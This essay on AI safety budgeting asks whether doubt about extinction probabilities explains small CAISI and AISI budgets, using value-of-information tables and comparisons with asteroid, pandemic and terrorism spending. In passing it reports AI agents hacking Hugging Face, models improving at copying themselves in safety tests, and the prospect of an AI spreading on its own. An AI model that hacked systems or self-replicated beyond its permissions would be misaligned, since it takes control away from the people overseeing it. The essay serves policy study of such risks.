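Testing and research can also be worth paying for because they help a government decide what to do next. Suppose a government thinks the probability of extinction from AI is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5%, and is considering a $100 billion programme that would remove one-thousandth of the risk. If the risk is 5%, the programme brings $170 billion of benefit, for a net gain of $70 billion. If the risk is 0.01%, the benefit is only $0.34 billion, and the government loses nearly all of the $100 billion.

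An official who acts on the 5% figure approves the programme and loses about $15 billion on average, while one who acts on the 0.01% figure rejects it and gains nothing. An official who can first find out which figure is right approves the programme only when it is worthwhile, and gains $35 billion on average. Knowing which figure is right is therefore worth up to $35 billion, about 400 times IFP's full budget.

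The table shows the value of a perfect answer. Real research gives less certain answers, so the table also shows the value of studies that point to the right figure 95% or 80% of the time.

| Initial chance that the risk is 5% | Perfect answer | Right 95% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $35 billion | $31 billion | $18 billion |
| 10% | $7 billion | $2.2 billion | 0 |
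| 1% | $0.7 billion | 0 | 0 |

The zeros appear where even an alarming result would not change the decision. The programme is worth buying only if the chance that the risk is 5% exceeds about 59%. Someone who starts at 10% and gets an alarming result from the less accurate study should raise that chance only to 31%. Research is therefore worth something to confident sceptics only if it is very reliable. A government that starts at 90% would approve the programme without any research, but a perfect answer would still be worth about $10 billion to it, because it could cancel the programme if the risk turned out to be low.

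An unreliable estimate of extinction risk is a good reason to pay for tests, monitoring and research into how AI systems behave, but not to fund the $100 billion programme straight away. A government that doesn't know whether alignment research works can likewise fund some to find out.

### When finding out is worth nothing

Research is useless to a decision-maker if no feasible result would change their decision. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, even a finding that an AI could survive and spread on its own would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk only from 0.1% to about 1%. The $100 billion programme is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 2.9%, so they would still reject it.

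If a smaller programme could remove the same one-thousandth of the risk for $10 billion, it would cost more than it was worth at 0.1% but bring a net gain of $24 billion at 1%. The sceptics gave the finding about a 1% chance, so looking for it would be worth about $240 million even to them, nearly three times IFP's full annual budget. This assumes that such a programme exists and that the answer arrives in time to use it.

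Research also has no value if it changes beliefs but not policy. In Britain, it seems to have changed what the government says. AISI told Burnham in a November letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham drew on the institute's advice, but so far he has offered only a set of principles, which may or may not lead to anything that lowers the risk.

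The American record is worse. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, and CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer found little sign that the tests influenced the decision. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. With $84 million a year CAISI could run better tests, but they would have almost no value as information if officials kept making decisions without them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects interest in CAISI to surge after a serious incident, and tests that nobody used this year might then matter a great deal.

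## Whether doubt is what keeps budgets small

If officials keep AI safety budgets small because they distrust extinction probabilities, their records and spending probably show it. They would have written down a probability and explained why it deserved little weight. They would fund research that could settle the question and change their budgets when something surprising happened. They would also spend similar amounts on other hazards that seemed about as likely and as deadly.

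### What officials write down

NIST's budget request for CAISI, one of the most detailed public justifications for an AI safety budget, gives no probability of a catastrophe. It measures success by the number of reports CAISI publishes on advanced models. With the extra $16 million requested, CAISI would publish eight reports in 2027 instead of four, and 12 in 2031 instead of five.

This is only weak evidence that doubt played no part, because the rest of the request is no more analytical. NIST proposes cutting quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%, and justifies both cuts in almost the same words, citing cost-effectiveness and "mission priorities". American agencies generally have to weigh costs and benefits for major regulations but not for budget requests, so an official with well-founded doubts about extinction would have had no obvious place to record them.

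AI was also the only NIST programme for which the administration wanted an increase in that request, which would cut the agency's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

In Congress, the doubts on record are about how much money CAISI needs. The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported authorising more than the bill's $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed removing a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, then withdrew the proposal, acknowledging that the right number wasn't yet clear.

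The House Intelligence Committee worried about too much scepticism, warning that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

Government economists are the natural people to assess the risk of extinction properly, but few have tried. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister said that economists had largely neglected this risk. They are used to recessions, floods and wars, after which the survivors rebuild. They may therefore have written few assessments because they lack the habit and the methods, not because they concluded that the risk is small.

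### Paying to find out

A government that withholds money because the evidence is poor should want better evidence. Britain's behaviour fits this fairly well. Its AI Security Institute exists largely to find out what advanced models can do, and ministers have kept increasing its budget.

The American record is mixed. Of the $16 million increase requested for CAISI, $11 million would pay for rapid testing. But ABC News reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, had lost staff and had no permanent director. Letting CAISI publish would cost almost nothing, so it is hard to see how doubt about the evidence could explain why it stopped.

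The government may still be learning about AI risks in private. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. His new AI task force started work in October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). These inquiries cost little, and they are what one would expect from a government unsure how worried to be.

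### Whether the 2026 incidents changed budgets

CAISI's appropriation stayed flat from fiscal 2024 to 2026, although AI models had become far better at copying themselves in the British institute's tests. Those results had no visible effect on the American budget, whether or not they should have changed anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

The administration's request for $27 million can't be a response to the summer's incidents either, because it went to Congress in April, months before Obernolte cited the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason to support CAISI. The centre's yearly allocation was still the same in November, according to ABC News. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the Senate's draft spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI as a field in which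 the country should stay ahead, but has no figure for CAISI. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, so Congress could still add money.

Spending requests can move much faster than this. On 12 November, the administration asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernise air traffic control, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The next day, the aviation regulator halted flights nationwide. By 17 November, the request had grown to $50.1 billion, an increase of more than 1,300 times CAISI's funding for 2026. Officials may have had the larger figure ready before the flights stopped, and Congress has not yet agreed to it. Still, no comparable request for CAISI seems to have followed the summer's incidents.

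Britain increased AISI's budget by £120 million after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The timing suggests that this evidence influenced the decision, but the government's stated reason was that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. HM Treasury announced the money alongside help for British AI companies, in a package that Koopman put at more than £700 million. Ministers could have decided this without changing their minds about extinction, or without having a view on it.

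### Asteroids, pandemics and terrorism

Asteroid impacts have the best-measured probabilities of any hazard considered here, yet spending on them has not followed those probabilities. NASA's budget for finding asteroids and comets that come near the Earth grew from $4 million in fiscal 2009 to $40 million in 2014, and the United States spent roughly $300 million on planetary defence in 2025. By 2009, astronomers had already found most of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across, and none of those was on course to hit the Earth soon, so the estimated danger from the largest impacts had fallen a long way before spending rose about 75-fold. There was still a good case for looking for smaller asteroids, but that case was at least as strong in 2009, when spending was much lower.

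Pandemics are much more likely. Records of epidemics over the past four centuries suggest that one as deadly as COVID-19 has very roughly a 2% chance of starting in any year. That probability changes slowly, but government funding comes in bursts. Congress provided about $6 billion in 2005 and 2006 after an outbreak of bird flu in Asia, more than $7 billion in 2009 for swine flu, and $5.4 billion in 2014 for Ebola. In 2021, while COVID-19 was still killing Americans, the White House proposed a $65 billion programme to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never fully funded it.

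Terrorism is the most expensive of the three. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, estimated that the United States spent over $1 trillion more on domestic security in the decade after 11 September than it would have at earlier levels. They found that officials focused on worst cases and added probabilities they should have multiplied. For example, an attack that needs three separate steps, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, not 30%.

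Their break-even calculation resembles the one for AI. Extra public spending was about $75 billion a year. They assumed that it cut the risk by 45%, and that a bomb like the one that failed to go off in Times Square in 2010 would have done about $100 million of damage:

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

The spending was therefore worthwhile only if terrorists would otherwise have carried out more than four such attacks every day. For attacks as destructive as those of 11 September, which did perhaps $200 billion of damage, the same formula gives a threshold of about five every six years. The Independent Institute, summarising the work, calls the assumptions about effectiveness very charitable.

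Mueller and Stewart think terrorism was better understood than a defender of the spending might claim. They point to decades of data on how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do, and to insurers with a strong financial reason to study both. But those data are little help in estimating the risk of an attack far worse than any before it, such as one with a nuclear weapon. Vice-President Dick Cheney reportedly said in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain. Officials had no comparable cases from which to estimate that danger, just as they have none for extinction from AI, but they still spent enormous sums.

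Very large budgets, like very small ones, can evidently be set without adequate written risk assessments. The Department of Homeland Security had a very large budget for counterterrorism, but a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found no method of risk analysis there that was good enough to support its counterterrorism decisions, according to the Cato Institute (2022). The department did have such methods for natural hazards.

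The next table compares American spending on each hazard with the deaths expected from it in an average year. The pandemic budget is a rough figure for vaccines, stockpiles and hospital preparations, and the terrorism budget is the extra spending from around 2010.

| Hazard | Yearly risk to an American | Basis of the probability | Yearly spending | Spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
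| Asteroid strike that destroys the country | 1 in 420,000 | Observed impacts and physics | $300 million | $370,000 |
| Pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 | 1 in 14,000 | Past epidemics | about $3.5 billion | $150,000 |
| Terrorism | 1 in 3.5 million | Past attacks | $75 billion | $800 million |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters' 2022 median | 1 in 19,000 | Judgement | $15 million | $850 |
| Extinction from AI, titotal's main assumptions | 1 in 3 million | Judgement, heavily discounted | $15 million | $140,000 |

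The government spends hundreds of times less per expected death on AI than on asteroids, according to the superforecasters' figures. Using titotal's figures, which apply the harshest discount considered so far, it spends about as much per expected death on AI as on pandemics. So the comparison with asteroids and pandemics can't rule out that officials are very sceptical and budget accordingly.

Terrorism doesn't fit any such pattern. On titotal's assumptions, an American is about as likely to die in an AI extinction as in a terrorist attack, but the counterterrorism budget is 5,000 times larger than the AI safety budget. The estimate of terrorism risk includes the deaths of 11 September, so the security spending that followed can't be the reason the estimate is so low. The Cato Institute points out that it is also below the yearly risk of about one in a million that regulators tend to accept.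 These ratios don't measure how much good an extra dollar would do, and part of the counterterrorism budget protects buildings and businesses as well as lives, but neither point comes close to explaining why that budget is several thousand times larger.

Countries facing the same danger also spend very different amounts on it. According to *Putting terrorism risks in context* (2014), Britain, Canada and Australia each spend proportionately less than half as much on homeland security as the United States, although Britain may well face a greater threat from terrorists inside its borders. On AI safety, Britain spends far more than the United States relative to its economy. Officials in both countries can read the same surveys and forecasts, so their budgets must depend heavily on something other than the published probabilities, though British officials may simply find those probabilities more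 convincing.

### Voters and rare disasters

Governments underspend on preventing some disasters whose probabilities nobody seriously disputes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with presidential election results. Between 1988 and 2004, doubling relief payments before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point. Preparedness spending had no such effect, although each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. Floods and hurricanes happen often enough for officials to estimate their frequency, so doubt about probabilities is a poor explanation for this neglect.

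Later research offers evidence against the claim that voters don't care. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found in 2022 that voters valued preparedness as much as relief, but that legislators typically assume the opposite. If so, politicians neglect prevention because they misread the public. Voters may also have a sensible reason for rewarding relief, since they can see a relief payment arrive but can't easily tell whether money for preparedness is doing any good. That would be doubt about effectiveness rather than probability.

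These findings only partly carry over to AI. Extinction would leave nobody to receive relief, so politicians can't be neglecting prevention to hand out money afterwards. They could still expect few votes for preventing a disaster that most people would never know they had avoided.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), Wiener, a law professor, gives three reasons why societies neglect very rare catastrophes. People judge danger by what they can remember, and nobody remembers an event that has never happened. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths may move them little more than a million would. And the threat of punishment deters people less, because a large enough catastrophe would destroy the courts and voters who could hold anyone responsible.

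People can learn from their mistakes with ordinary shared problems. Fishermen who see their catches shrink, for example, may eventually agree to limits. Extinction would leave no one to learn from it, and Wiener argues that this, more than uncertainty itself, is the best reason for acting in advance. He also warns that hasty precautions can create new catastrophic risks, so his argument supports careful analysis before any large programme.

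Wiener expects experts to worry about rare catastrophes more than the public does. That was probably true of AI in 2016, but by 2026 most Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Public indifference therefore no longer explains CAISI's budget well, although worried voters may still care more about prices or healthcare when choosing a candidate.

The point about punishment fits terrorism spending fairly well. After an attack, survivors, journalists and investigators ask why officials didn't prevent it. Mueller and Stewart's paper for the Cato Institute describes decision-makers as too afraid of being criticized for relaxing security measures, and of what might happen if they failed to overreact. Elsewhere, Mueller and Stewart add that this fear may be exaggerated, because the public has often accepted a restrained response. Extinction would leave nobody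 to assign blame, whereas an AI disaster that killed thousands would leave plenty of people to do so, and budgets might then rise quickly.

### Other countries, China and the companies

A government that helps prevent human extinction pays the whole cost of its efforts but gets only a small share of the benefit. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and British residents are less than 1%. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay, which probably lowers spending everywhere.

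Free riding can't explain which countries spend more. Measured in lives, the United States would receive about five times as much of the benefit as Britain, so it has less reason to leave the work to others. Yet it spends less than Britain, even in absolute terms. The American share of the benefit is also large enough to matter, since the break-even figures for CAISI counted only American lives.

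Competition with China gives the government a reason to avoid strict AI rules, but it also seems to have helped CAISI's budget and influenced how the centre spends it. Trump has said he won't allow AI development to slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Spending on tests, however, needn't delay anyone. When Gates and Szakal presented the request for CAISI in June, they listed American "dominance over foreign competitors" and the study of Chinese models among its aims.

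Industry lobbying is more likely to have limited CAISI's authority than its budget. Companies have an interest in weakening a body that looks for faults in their products, and some critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could be altered or muted to suit them. But OpenAI publicly urged policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, and a software trade association joined a call in April for Congress to increase its budget. A company can benefit from a well-funded tester that has no power over it, because it can offer the tests as an alternative to binding rules.

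### How long budgets take

American budgets adjust slowly even when nobody objects. An agency starts planning more than a year before the money arrives. Gates and Szakal's timeline shows officials beginning work on fiscal 2028 while Congress was still considering fiscal 2027. An incident in the summer of 2026 came too late for the 2027 request, so through the ordinary process it would first affect the budget for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

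Congress can act sooner by changing the request, but it starts from last year's figures and works within a ceiling. The House bill gives NIST's research programmes $725 million, which is $119 million less than in 2026, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Any increase for CAISI would have to come from laboratories that are already facing cuts. If Congress doesn't pass a budget in time, stopgap laws usually keep agencies at the previous year's rate and stop them from starting new work.

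A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can announce new spending and be fairly sure of getting it. This may explain part of the difference between the two countries, even if their beliefs are the same. It doesn't explain why Britain began with a much larger budget, which probably has more to do with its government's early decision to make AI safety a national speciality.

Slow budgeting is the explanation with the most direct support in the United States, because the requests, ceilings and deadlines are on record. It best explains the past year, but CAISI's budget was also flat for the two years before that. The growth of asteroid spending suggests that a new field can take a decade or more to get substantial funding.

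### Unwritten doubt

Sceptics can fairly answer most of this by pointing out that officials seldom write down why they didn't do something. A budget official who finds the extinction estimates unconvincing never suggests giving CAISI $1 billion, and nobody drafts a memo explaining why. Even Obernolte, who called the proposed funding insufficient, asked for only $100 million. Doubt may have kept budgets small by limiting what anyone thought was worth asking for.

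Doubt could well be keeping budgets small, but inattention would leave the same record. Interviewers might distinguish the two by asking officials what they would have requested if they had been certain that the probability of extinction was 5%. Doubt was holding the budget down if they would have requested much more, but not if the same spending ceiling would have limited them anyway.

The doubt would also have to come from the sceptical argument about the estimates. Someone who dismisses extinction because it sounds like a film plot might approve the same budget as someone who has noticed that the estimates lack a reference class and considered how far to discount them, but only the second person would be acting on that argument.

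A second reply is that neglect of other dangers doesn't show that AI deserves more money. Mueller and Stewart want governments to spend less on terrorism, not to raise other spending to match it. If the counterterrorism budget is too large, it can't be a standard for AI. The pandemic budget may be too small to be one. AI may get about as much per expected death as pandemics do on titotal's assumptions, but Shulman and Thornley think governments spend far too little on pandemics too.

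Some sceptics add that a government would soon run out of money if it tried to guard against every small and uncertain risk of catastrophe. This would be a serious problem if there were thousands of such risks, but Ensia's *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios* lists only seven besides climate change. One of those, the creation of a strange form of matter that swallows the Earth, needs hardly any budget. A treasury can assess so few dangers one at a time, as a household does when choosing which kinds of insurance to buy.

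The administration's request for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027, should provide better evidence about its motives because officials will have prepared it after the summer's incidents. A large increase for CAISI would suggest that earlier budgets were small because officials were waiting for evidence or because the budgets lagged behind events. If officials could have requested more but still asked for about $27 million, it would be more plausible that they privately doubt the danger.
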